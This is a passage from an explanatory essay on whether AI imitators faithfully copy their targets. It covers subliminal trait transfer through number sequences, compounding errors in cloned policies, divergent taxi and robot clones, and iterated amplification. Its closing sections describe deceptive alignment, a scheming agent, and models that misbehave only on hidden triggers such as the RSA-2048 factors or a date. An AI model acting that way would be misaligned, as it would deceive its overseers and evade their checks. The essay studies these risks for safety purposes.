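All the variants in a set come from one copy, so they may understate the full range of near-equivalent copies. They also do not show how often two independently made copies would disagree, because an attacker would not normally produce a copy by disabling random units. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the whole attack with new seeds and queries, then compare the resulting copies with one another and with the target.

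### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire behaviour from training data that contain no reference to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls. They then had this teacher write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. The student was the same model without the prompt. After fine-tuning on the numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often.

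Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and a 7-billion-parameter model. The original model chose cats in 3.1% of answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1%. The 2.9% result shows that training on numbers alone did not create the preference.

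Cloud and colleagues also devised a version with small networks, which shows the role of the starting weights more clearly. Each network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten. The student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. When Li and colleagues ran this experiment, a student with the same random starting weights as its teacher recognised 75.2% of real digits, while one with different starting weights recognised 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

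### Why the starting weights matter

A toy network shows how this can happen. Its digit output is a · u · x and its extra output is b · u · x, where x is the input and u is a weight both outputs share. The teacher starts with a = 3, b = 2 and u = 1, and learning about digits raises u to 1.5. This changes its digit output from 3x to 4.5x and its extra output from 2x to 3x.

A student that has the same starting weights and trains only u must raise u to 1.5 to match the extra output, so its digit output also becomes 4.5x. A student that starts with b = −1 needs u = −3, which makes its digit output −9x. Both students match the extra output perfectly, but only the first acquires the teacher's behaviour on digits.

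Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for a single small step of training. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights, taken at the shared starting point. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step on the squared error, with step size η, therefore changes the student's weights by

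s = η · JᵀJΔ.

To check whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

Δ · s = η · ‖JΔ‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the developer uses. If Δ came from a gradient step on the teacher's own task, the student's step also reduces the loss on that task, to a first approximation, unless JΔ is zero. The guarantee does not hold for a student that starts from different parameters than the teacher, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ.

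Real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked 100 students through the digit experiment. The gradients for imitating the extra outputs and for recognising digits pointed partly the same way on 78% of steps. On average they were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.0075), but the small overlap accumulated, and the students ended with an average accuracy of 55% on real digits.

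Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each training step that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the imitation loss curves looked the same as before. Both groups of students had the same kind of shared start and nearly the same imitation error, but only the group trained without this intervention could recognise digits. Ordinary training would not have produced the other group, since the intervention required labelled digits. The result still shows that the starting weights and the course of training, rather than the imitation error, determined the untaught behaviour in this experiment.

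Stanton and colleagues found no such benefit from sharing the teacher's initial weights. Students that started from those weights agreed with their teacher on 77.1% of test photographs, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights. This test measured the outputs that the students were trained to match, whereas the digit experiment measured outputs excluded from the imitation loss. Sharing initial weights may therefore matter most for behaviour that the distillation data do not determine.

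### When teacher and student start from different models

In the language-model experiments, the shared starting weights are those of a pretrained model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) suggest why sharing them matters in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. Adding this direction changes answers about animals in an obvious way, but its effect on number sequences is specific to the model. Directions taken from one model, OLMo, made number sequences from another, Qwen, harder to predict.

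Skills can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. In the most successful set-up, a student that began as the same model as the teacher improved by 32.5 percentage points, to 59.8%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

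Some transfer occurs even without a shared starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small Pythia language models. They counted the students that were more likely to choose the teacher's favourite animal than any control student was. The last column gives the median rise in that probability among only those students.

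| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Random starting weights for pretraining | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |

All these proportions are far above chance, so the effect does not require a shared start, but it is typically small without one. Sharing the pretraining corpus can also matter more than sharing the random weights from which pretraining began. Among OLMo models, the median rise was 3.4 points when teacher and student shared only the corpus, and 2.1 points when they shared only those weights.

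Soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each next token, made transfer between different models easier. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary text and learn from these probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The probabilities partly reveal the preference, because they include one for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from a 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

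The training method also affects the student's behaviour, even when the teacher, student and data stay the same. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits passed to the student only under low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how each weight matrix can change, and disappeared when all the weights could change freely. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later showed that traits can also pass without this restriction when there is more data. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, the most restricted student named cats 87% of the time and an unrestricted one 3%. With 500,000 sequences, the unrestricted student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

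These changes are hard to detect from held-out error. When Feng and colleagues trained students repeatedly on the same 10,000 sequences, accuracy on held-out sequences stopped improving within a few epochs, but the preference for cats kept rising. Direct tests can also miss the trait. One student that Nief and colleagues trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

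## Whether cloned policies with equal error act alike

A policy's action helps decide its next input, whereas a classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the car off-centre, and a careful driver may have provided few such images to learn from. Imitation error measures a clone in situations the target got into, but in use the clone faces situations its own actions produce. Text generation works the same way, because each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

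### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone picks a different action from its target on a fraction ε of steps in the states the target visits, and the task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the clone's total penalty exceeds the target's by at most T²ε. The clone departs from the target at some point with probability at most Tε, and after that it may be in unfamiliar states and go wrong on every remaining step, which adds a penalty of up to T.

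With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10. A clone that never recovered from its first mistake would average about 4.9 wrong actions per attempt, whereas a classifier with the same error rate would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 separate inputs. Errors do grow quadratically in some tasks, but in many they grow more slowly because the clone can recover, as a driver who drifts can usually steer back.

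The same reasoning limits how often two clones can behave differently. If the target always acts the same way in the same state, two clones in identical surroundings can differ only after one of them has departed from the target. They therefore behave identically in at least a fraction 1 − 2Tε of attempts, or 80% in this example. The earlier limit of 2e on their disagreement does not apply to the other attempts, because the clones may be in states the target never visited.

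Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer runs the clone, records the states it reaches, asks the target what it would have done in each, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. The extra loss then grows only in proportion to T, provided that the target could recover from a single wrong action with little added loss. Like query by committee, DAgger needs a target that can still answer questions, but the developer does not have to guess which inputs the clone will meet.

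Later work showed that ordinary cloning can also avoid quadratic growth. Foster, Block and Misra (*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, 2024) studied cloning with log loss, the sum of log(1/p) over the demonstrated actions, where p is the probability the clone gave to each. They assume that the target is deterministic, the model class contains it, and the clone uses the same parameters at every step. The chance that the clone departs from the target at least once in an attempt then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, however long the attempt lasts. The clone and target pass through the same states until their actions first differ, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting.

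This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead show how small the error over a whole attempt becomes as data accumulate. If the target acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the task's length.

Continuous actions, such as the angle of a joint, are harder to clone because a clone can hardly ever match them exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps small disturbances by itself. Their proof relies on underspecification. They construct two systems, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations.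 A simple clone that imitates the expert well must destabilise one of the two.

The theorem covers clones whose action is a smooth function of the current state, with or without noise that does not depend on the state. A clone may avoid the problem it describes by committing to several actions at a time or by using a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states can also prevent the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two of these remedies further.

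Feedback can also turn training noise that barely affects imitation error into large differences in performance. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned a network that controls a simulated two-legged walker, under conditions meant to make cloning easy. The original network and the simulator were deterministic, the clone could represent networks like the original, and it learned from 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. Imitation error on held-out data fell smoothly during training, but the reward the clone earned by walking varied widely, even between versions one training step apart.

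The swings persisted when the clone received fresh demonstrations at every training step, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Averaging the weights over recent training steps greatly reduced them. The origin of these differences fits the noise view, since no version had obviously learned a different rule, but the differences do not average out when one clone has to complete a long walk.

### One hundred clones of a taxi driver

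Compounding errors make it hard to tell whether two clones differ in what they have learned or only in when they make their first mistake. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) avoided this problem in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* by proving that many of their clones behaved identically on the original task, then changing the task.

The clones drive a simulated taxi that takes passengers to their destinations and must not run out of fuel. At each step the taxi can move north, east, south or west, pick up a passenger, or drop one off. Each clone's input is ten numbers, including the taxi's position, its fuel and how many jobs it has done. The first job is always the same, and later ones are random. A program called Storm computed a policy that is certain to complete five jobs. The researchers recorded the policy's action in every state of the task and trained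 100 neural networks, the clones, on these records, each with a different seed.

Test drives could not have proved that two clones were identical, because the jobs are random and any finite number of drives may miss a difference. Gross and colleagues used model checking, which covers every possibility:

1. Begin with the initial state and look up the clone's action there.
2. Add every state that could follow, with its probability.
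3. Repeat for each new state until no new ones appear.

This produces a Markov chain, a complete map of the states the clone can reach and the probability of each move between them. The maps of 82 clones were identical, and all 82 completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 fell into nine more groups, some of which never completed five jobs, even though every clone had trained on the same complete table of actions. The proof for the 82 covers every state they can reach in the five-job task, but they may choose different actions in states they never reach.

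The researchers also ranked the ten inputs by how strongly a small change in each affected a clone's output. Among the 21 clones with listed rankings, fuel came second for some and third for others, and the number of jobs done ranged from sixth to eighth. These differences are modest, and the same inputs came first and fifth for all 21 clones.

Gross and colleagues then took five of the identical clones with differing rankings and lengthened the taxi's shift. The table gives the probability of completing every job.

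| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best use of any clone's action | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
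| Expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At seven jobs, one clone always finishes, one almost always does, one usually fails and two never succeed. Even a test on six jobs would have given clones 1, 2 and 5 the same perfect score. Small errors compounding within the original task cannot explain these differences, because the clones acted identically in every state they reached there. The longer shift presumably produces inputs that were missing from the training table, such as a count of five finished jobs while the taxi is still working. A policy for five jobs has no entry for such states, so the expert's scores on longer shifts probably come from solving the longer task afresh.

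Majority voting takes the action that most of the five clones choose. At seven jobs it always succeeds, while a randomly chosen clone would succeed 42% of the time. At eight jobs it always fails, although clone 2 alone would sometimes finish. Voting stops helping once most members are wrong, as it does in ensembles of classifiers.

The row for the best use of any clone's action gives the result when the taxi may take any action that at least one of the five clones would choose in each state, and the model checker finds the best way to use that freedom. The taxi can then always complete ten jobs, so the five clones together proposed enough right actions. But the checker found the successful route by working out the consequences of every choice in advance. A taxi that copied clone 1 throughout would obey the same rule and fail at seven jobs. The practical benefit is that a developer who already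 has an exact model of the world can search 6,209 states instead of 72,064.

Gross and colleagues do not explain how they chose the five clones, so it is unclear how often two of the 82 would diverge. They also did not test whether the differences in feature rankings caused the differences in success, and they used a tiny taxi environment with only one kind of change. Still, the experiment shows that clones that agree exactly in every state reachable in the original task can behave differently on a slightly longer one.

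### An earlier driving study

In an earlier study, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained policies on ten hours of simulated driving by an automated expert and tested them in heavy traffic, in a new town and new weather. Two policies that differed only in their random seed drove differently. One pressed the accelerator harder and hit other vehicles more often. The other completed more trips but tended to stop when there was no danger, so it ran out of time more often. Codevilla and colleagues did not compare the two policies' imitation errors, so the example does not show that the errors were equal.

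The study also reports a "variance" in success rate over 12 training runs, which reached 42% in dense traffic, or 38% when the networks started from weights pretrained on photographs. These figures cannot be variances in the usual sense, because a success rate lies between 0 and 1 and its variance is therefore at most 0.25, or about 0.27 with the standard correction for a sample of 12. The text describes success as changing by "up to 42%", which suggests the gap between the best and worst runs, but it does not define the term.

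If the 42-point figure is a gap between the best and worst policies, chance accounts for part of it. The benchmark has 25 routes, which would give 50 trials per run in two kinds of new weather. With 50 trials each, the best and worst of 12 equally good policies would typically differ by up to about 23 percentage points by chance. The 42 points exceed that range, but the 12 points reported for pretrained networks in regular traffic fall within it.

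Codevilla and colleagues also described an "inertia problem". In the demonstrations, a car that has stopped, for example at a red light, is usually still stopped a moment later. The clones learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and some stopped and never set off again. More demonstrations made this failure more common.

### A robot arm that may not start

Clones with nearly equal error also behaved differently on a real robot, where some failed in a similar way. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) used a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball lying alongside two red ones and drop it in a basket within 30 seconds. A person recorded demonstrations by remote control. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 of these and kept another 25 to measure held-out action error, the average gap between the joint positions a policy would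 command and those in the demonstration.

SmolVLA is a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Four SmolVLA models trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds had held-out errors within about 1% of each other. In ten robot trials per model, the arm often stayed in its resting position.

| Seed | Trials in which the arm started | Successes |
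|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |

A companion paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), finds that the arm starts moving more often with some seeds than with others, and that the difference is larger than chance would explain (p = 0.001). The evidence for a difference in overall success is borderline (p = 0.057). Once the arm moved, the four models succeeded at similar rates.

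Held-out demonstrations cannot contain a failure to start, because the person always moved the arm. They do contain the pause before the movement, which lasted a median of 2.8 seconds, when staying still is correct. On the robot, a policy that stays still receives almost the same camera image again, so it may keep staying still until time runs out. Suppose, for simplicity, that a policy's only mistake were to stay still on the last frame before the arm moves. An average demonstration has 514 frames, so the policy would be wrong on about 0.2% of them but would never do the task.

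Cowling tested this explanation on another type of policy, Diffusion Policy, by cutting the opening pause from its training data. The arm started in 4 of 110 trials before the change and 135 of 150 after it. Successes rose from 3 of 110 to 49 of 150. Held-out error got slightly worse, though the two versions were scored on different frames. The two sets of trials took place on different days, but a change in the robot is unlikely to explain the improvement, because a new model trained on the uncut data still failed to start in 9 of 10 trials.

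The pause cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two types, ACT and π0.5, learned from the same uncut demonstrations and always started. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds of movement at a time, longer than the typical pause, but π0.5 predicts only about 1.6 seconds, as SmolVLA does. Cowling has not yet retrained SmolVLA without the pause. The robot trials also took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations, but brighter light barely changed how often SmolVLA started (36 of 50 trials, compared with 32 of 50).

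### Whether held-out error predicts success

Within each type of policy, models with lower held-out error succeeded more often on the robot. But Cowling found that this relationship was no stronger than expected from the number of demonstrations, since more data both lowered error and raised success. Among models of one type trained on the same demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success ranged from −0.22 to +0.28, and none of the correlations was significant.

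Part of the reason is that ten trials measure success poorly. When Cowling tested the same model twice on the same ten ball placements, the number of successes differed by two on average. According to the companion paper, two models must differ by about six successes in ten for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The seeds of ACT and π0.5 generally differed by no more than chance allows, so there may have been little real difference for held-out error to predict. These results fit the noise view, although so few trials could also miss moderate differences.

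Diffusion Policy did show a large difference between seeds after Cowling cut the pause. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 trials and another in none of 20. Both moved the arm every time and usually missed the ball on the first attempt, but the better one often recovered and reached it later. Recovery from a missed grasp is another skill that smooth demonstrations may rarely include. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had failed succeeded in 7 of 10 trials and, six days later, in 2 of 10, so even a large difference between two sets of ten trials needs to be checked with repeat trials.

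For SmolVLA, held-out error was only weakly related to how often the arm started (a rank correlation of −0.18) but strongly related to success in the trials where it did start (−0.81). Held-out error therefore seems to measure how well a policy performs the part of the task that demonstrations cover. But the stronger correlation comes from pooling models trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, and success after starting also rose with the amount of data, so it does not show that we could use held-out error to pick the best of four seeds trained on the same data.

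The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a similar finding from other robots. In a comparison of six training methods on eight manipulation tasks, low held-out loss did not guarantee success. The survey recommends checking whether the demonstrations cover the states a policy reaches when it acts.

Cowling proposes a stress test for the arm that needs no robot trials. A developer would show each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, in which the arm is still at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move it within a second. Cowling does not yet know whether the result matches how often each policy starts moving the real arm.

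## What this means for replacing a system with its imitator

A developer who trusts an imitator can use it in place of its target. Iterated amplification repeats this replacement many times, and each new model learns from a system built from copies of the previous one. Whether this works depends on how much of its target's behaviour each imitator preserves when the only check is a low imitation error.

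### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks that one person can neither do nor judge well, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. A human expert, H, breaks the question into subquestions, such as what each design would cost. Copies of a model, X, answer these, and H combines the answers. The developer then trains X to predict the answers of the whole arrangement, human and copies together. Once X can give such answers alone, H and several copies of the improved X can take on harder questions. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as

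A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where A[n] is the model after n rounds, Amplify is the human working with copies of it, and Distil trains a faster model to imitate that combined system. The hope, as *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* puts it, is that an AI trained this way stays aligned with its user's interests and still performs as well as the best alternatives.

Each round replaces the combined system with its imitator. Christiano and colleagues also replace the human, H, with a second imitator, H′, to save H's time. They train H′ to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, then use it to help produce X's training data.

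The method was tested on five toy tasks, with a hand-written algorithm in the role of H. In one task, X is given a rule that shuffles 64 items and must find where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. To find the result of four shuffles, H queries X for the result of two, then for the result of two more from there. H can look up a single shuffle, so X first learns to do two or three, then four to seven, and so on up to 63. On all five tasks, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the right answers. X needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm, while that model needed tens of millions of labelled examples.

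X was always less accurate than the combined system it imitated. The combined system was slightly less accurate on each level of questions than X was on the level below, because it needed several correct sub-answers at once. The losses stayed small enough for the method to work. But every question had one right answer and the algorithm followed fixed rules, so the experiments provide little evidence about imitating a person's judgement, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

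### A human who consults copies of themselves

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the ideal that the process aims at. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH".

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that repeated imitation leads to HCH only in the limit of perfect prediction on all possible inputs, which would take infinite data, model size and training time. Christiano also defines a version that someone could build with a real prediction algorithm, P. It outputs P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same version. The human at each level hears P's predictions instead of real answers, so P's mistakes can enter at every level.

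Even perfect prediction may leave HCH undetermined. Suppose Hugh passes a question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer. The machine will then have predicted Hugh perfectly whether it answers "yes" or "no". When a commenter asked about such cases, Christiano agreed that HCH has a whole class of solutions unless every chain of questions must end, and that ruling out a bad one takes work.

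In one of the toy tasks, H must find the first step on the shortest path between two points. H asks X the same question, compares X's suggestion with a second candidate, sometimes a neighbouring point chosen at random, and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. Better answers therefore tend to replace poor ones, but few public policy questions allow such a simple comparison.

### From low error to a faithful copy

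Replacing a system with its imitator relies on an inference with two premises:

1. The imitator has a low error on held-out questions.
2. A low error picks out one behaviour, so a model that matches the target on those questions also matches it on others.
3. Therefore, the imitator will do what the target would do on new questions.

A developer can measure whether the first premise holds. Predictive multiplicity undermines the second, because many models can have similarly low error and still behave differently on inputs from a different distribution. Even the cloned taxi drivers that acted identically throughout their original task behaved differently when the shift got longer.

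If the second premise fails, the conclusion that the imitator is a copy lacks support, but it may still be true. Showing that it is false requires a question on which the imitator's answers differ from the target's by more than the target's own answers vary. If the target always answers a given question the same way, a disagreement between two imitators proves that at least one of them is not an exact copy, but the other may be. Retraining experiments therefore can't show that a particular imitator is not a copy if nobody has tested it on new questions.

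Iteration adds a difficulty because the target changes from round to round. Suppose two developers begin with the same human and the same data but use different seeds, and their first models agree on almost everything. The models differ on a rare subquestion about how much a year of road closures would harm a village with only one road. One model rates the harm as severe and the other as moderate. The human relies on these answers and recommends a different transit design in each case. The next two models learn from those recommendations. Both can have zero imitation error, because each developer measures it against their own combined system, even though the two models now give conflicting advice.

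How fast small differences build up depends on how the errors are distributed. If an answer needs 20 sub-answers and each matches the target's with an independent probability of 99.5%, all 20 match about 90% of the time (0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905). In the worst case, the next model differs from the target on the remaining 10% of answers plus another 0.5%. With 20 sub-answers again, the upper bound on this error rate passes 100% one round later. In practice, the human may notice an odd sub-answer, and many wrong sub-answers would not change the final answer. Errors in the toy tasks stayed far below the bound, partly because X kept training on easier questions while it learned harder ones.

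Now suppose that the imitator always fails on one kind of subquestion, such as the cost of tunnelling under a river, and that a tenth of all transit questions include exactly one such subquestion. The imitator still matches on 99.5% of subquestions, and 10% of questions still contain a mismatch. But now only cities with a river to cross get bad estimates, and they get one every time. Comparing several imitators would expose most independent errors, but not a failure on river tunnels that they all share.

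### What a well-fitting model might do elsewhere

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* deals with a possibility worse than the unintentional errors described so far. A model may perform well on the training distribution but behave unacceptably on some input it meets in use. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes one way this could happen, called deceptive alignment. A trained model might plan towards its own objective, and do what training rewards only as a means to that objective. Its training error could be as low as that of a model with no such plan.

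Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should end up with something close to a planning process.

By contrast, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator that gained total control over humanity would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, because no human has ever done so. In reply to Krueger, they argue that a model has to account for all its training data, and that a rule that acts like a human in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few is more cumbersome than one that acts like a human throughout.

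They make two objections to deceptive alignment in imitators. First, a planner inside the network would have no reason to think its outputs affect a lasting outside world, because it would never have observed them doing so. A simpler picture, in which everything relevant ends with the current computation, would fit its experience equally well. Second, the planner would do nothing during training except approve the output of whatever part of the network does the imitating. Training should therefore destroy the planner by putting its weights to better use.

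These arguments concern which well-fitting model training tends to produce, so they are compatible with the point that low error alone does not determine which model results. They are the right kind of argument, since training sometimes does favour one solution consistently, as it did with the networks that relied on colour. The second objection seems weaker for a network with spare capacity, because training puts little pressure on weights that hardly affect the loss. The claim that an advanced imitator will imitate humans well in new situations assumes much of what the copy inference is meant to prove. However, Cohen and Hutter don't need an exact copy, only an imitator that keeps one very broad trait shared by everyone in the training data. That trait is probably much easier to preserve than the answer to a particular question about a village road.

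### Acceptable rather than identical

The same point yields a general reply to the copy inference: a developer may only need an acceptable imitator. On this idea, which Hubinger borrows from Christiano, a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average should be good enough, and requiring acceptable behaviour shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Making an honest mistake and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable, so many different imitators could pass.

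An exact copy may not be desirable. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a model trained to predict the actions of an agent that schemes against its developer. The agent might be able to influence how further training changes it, but a model that only predicts the agent's actions might not.

This reply replaces one behaviour with a range, but the developer still has to show that the imitator stays within the range on new inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works through the simplest case, in which a model has a fixed chance of behaving unacceptably on each input. Suppose it has behaved acceptably n times in training and will face m more inputs of the same kind in use. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is

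m / (n + m + 1).

After a million acceptable answers, the chance of at least one unacceptable answer is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and about 50% over the next million. This calculation assumes that training and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a model that fails only on shifted inputs. Repeatedly replacing a system with its imitator causes a separate problem, because a mistake in one round becomes training data for the next.

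### Comparing the target with itself

People sometimes contradict themselves, like the doctor with the borderline scan, so an imitator of a person should not have to match every answer. It is fairer to compare how often the imitator differs from the target with target-to-target disagreement, which is how often two independent answers from the target differ. If the imitator's rate is no higher, it has shown no excess error. The developer should leave enough time between the target's two answers for the person to forget the first, or the person will look more consistent than they are. In later rounds the target is a human working with copies of a model, and the developer can measure target-to-target disagreement by running that whole arrangement twice.

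An imitator can pass this test and still be much worse than the person. Suppose a planner answers yes-or-no questions and slips at random on 0.5% of them. Asked the same question twice, the planner gives different answers about 1% of the time. An imitator that never slips at random but always gets a fixed 0.5% of questions wrong also differs from the planner about 1% of the time, half through the planner's slips and half through its own errors. Asking again would correct most of the planner's slips but none of the imitator's errors.

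The developer can catch this by asking for several answers to each question, or by comparing the rates separately for each kind of question. If a kind makes up only one question in a million, there may be no answers to compare. The measurement also covers only the questions in the sample, so a result on ordinary transit questions does not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Training on the questions that arrive

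A developer can keep training the imitator on the questions it receives in use. Shifted inputs then enter the training data, and the imitator's average error on them should fall. This works well if the target can still answer and a few wrong answers do little damage, because the developer can correct the imitator before the harm adds up.

In iterated amplification, the new labels come from the combined system of the human and the current model. If the model underrates the harm to villages and the human accepts its sub-answers, training on the new labels will reinforce the mistake. Christiano and colleagues also point out that the training questions have to cover every subquestion the human asks, as well as the questions users care about. A new kind of question can lead to subquestions that the model was not trained on.

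Irreversible errors are a harder problem. If each answer has a 99.99% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance of getting through 10,000 answers without one is only about 37%, even though the average looks excellent. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) judge a learner by the product of these chances. The learner can ask a mentor what to do but never finds out how close it came to disaster. They prove that in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

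They also prove that a learner can ask ever more rarely while its total added chance of catastrophe approaches zero. This requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless, and that an action that was safe for one input is probably safe for a similar one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same basic rule, in which the learner acts alone when the situation is close to one the mentor has already dealt with and otherwise asks. The condition about similar inputs can fail if the learner measures similarity badly, for example by counting shared words, the shortcut that caused errors in the copies of BERT.

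The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses disagreement among well-fitting models to decide when to ask the demonstrator what to do. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.1. It asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3.

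Cohen and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a travel agency with three clients, who quit if their restaurant recommendations clearly failed to match their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it queried the demonstrator an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or on about 4% of recommendations, and no client quit. They also prove a limit on how likely the imitator can make an event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge.

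This method has the imitator ask before anyone acts, so it can prevent a first mistake, unlike querying the target on disagreements to collect training data. But the guarantee requires the demonstrator's true policy to be among the candidate models, with enough initial weight for the imitator to consider it. The simulation included the true policy by design. If the candidates are a few neural networks, they might all give the same wrong answer to a rare question, and the imitator would then act without asking.

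### Searching for bad inputs

A developer can look for inputs on which the imitator fails and train on them before a dangerous question arrives. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an attempt to do this with a classifier meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt. People searched for injuries that the classifier missed, some using a tool that made the search easier, and the researchers added these examples to the training data.

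Such searches are worthwhile because average skill is a poor guide to the worst case. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that AlphaZero-style game-playing systems, which beat every human in ordinary play, were highly vulnerable to opponents trained to exploit them. Finding a failure also shows that the imitator is not a copy of the target. But to recognise a failure, the searcher must know what the target would have done or be able to see that the output is unacceptable.

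A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because some inputs are easier to recognise than to construct. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. A searcher could not produce that input, but the model could quickly recognise it by multiplying the factors. A model that misbehaves after a certain date would be easier to catch, because a searcher can put a false date in the input.

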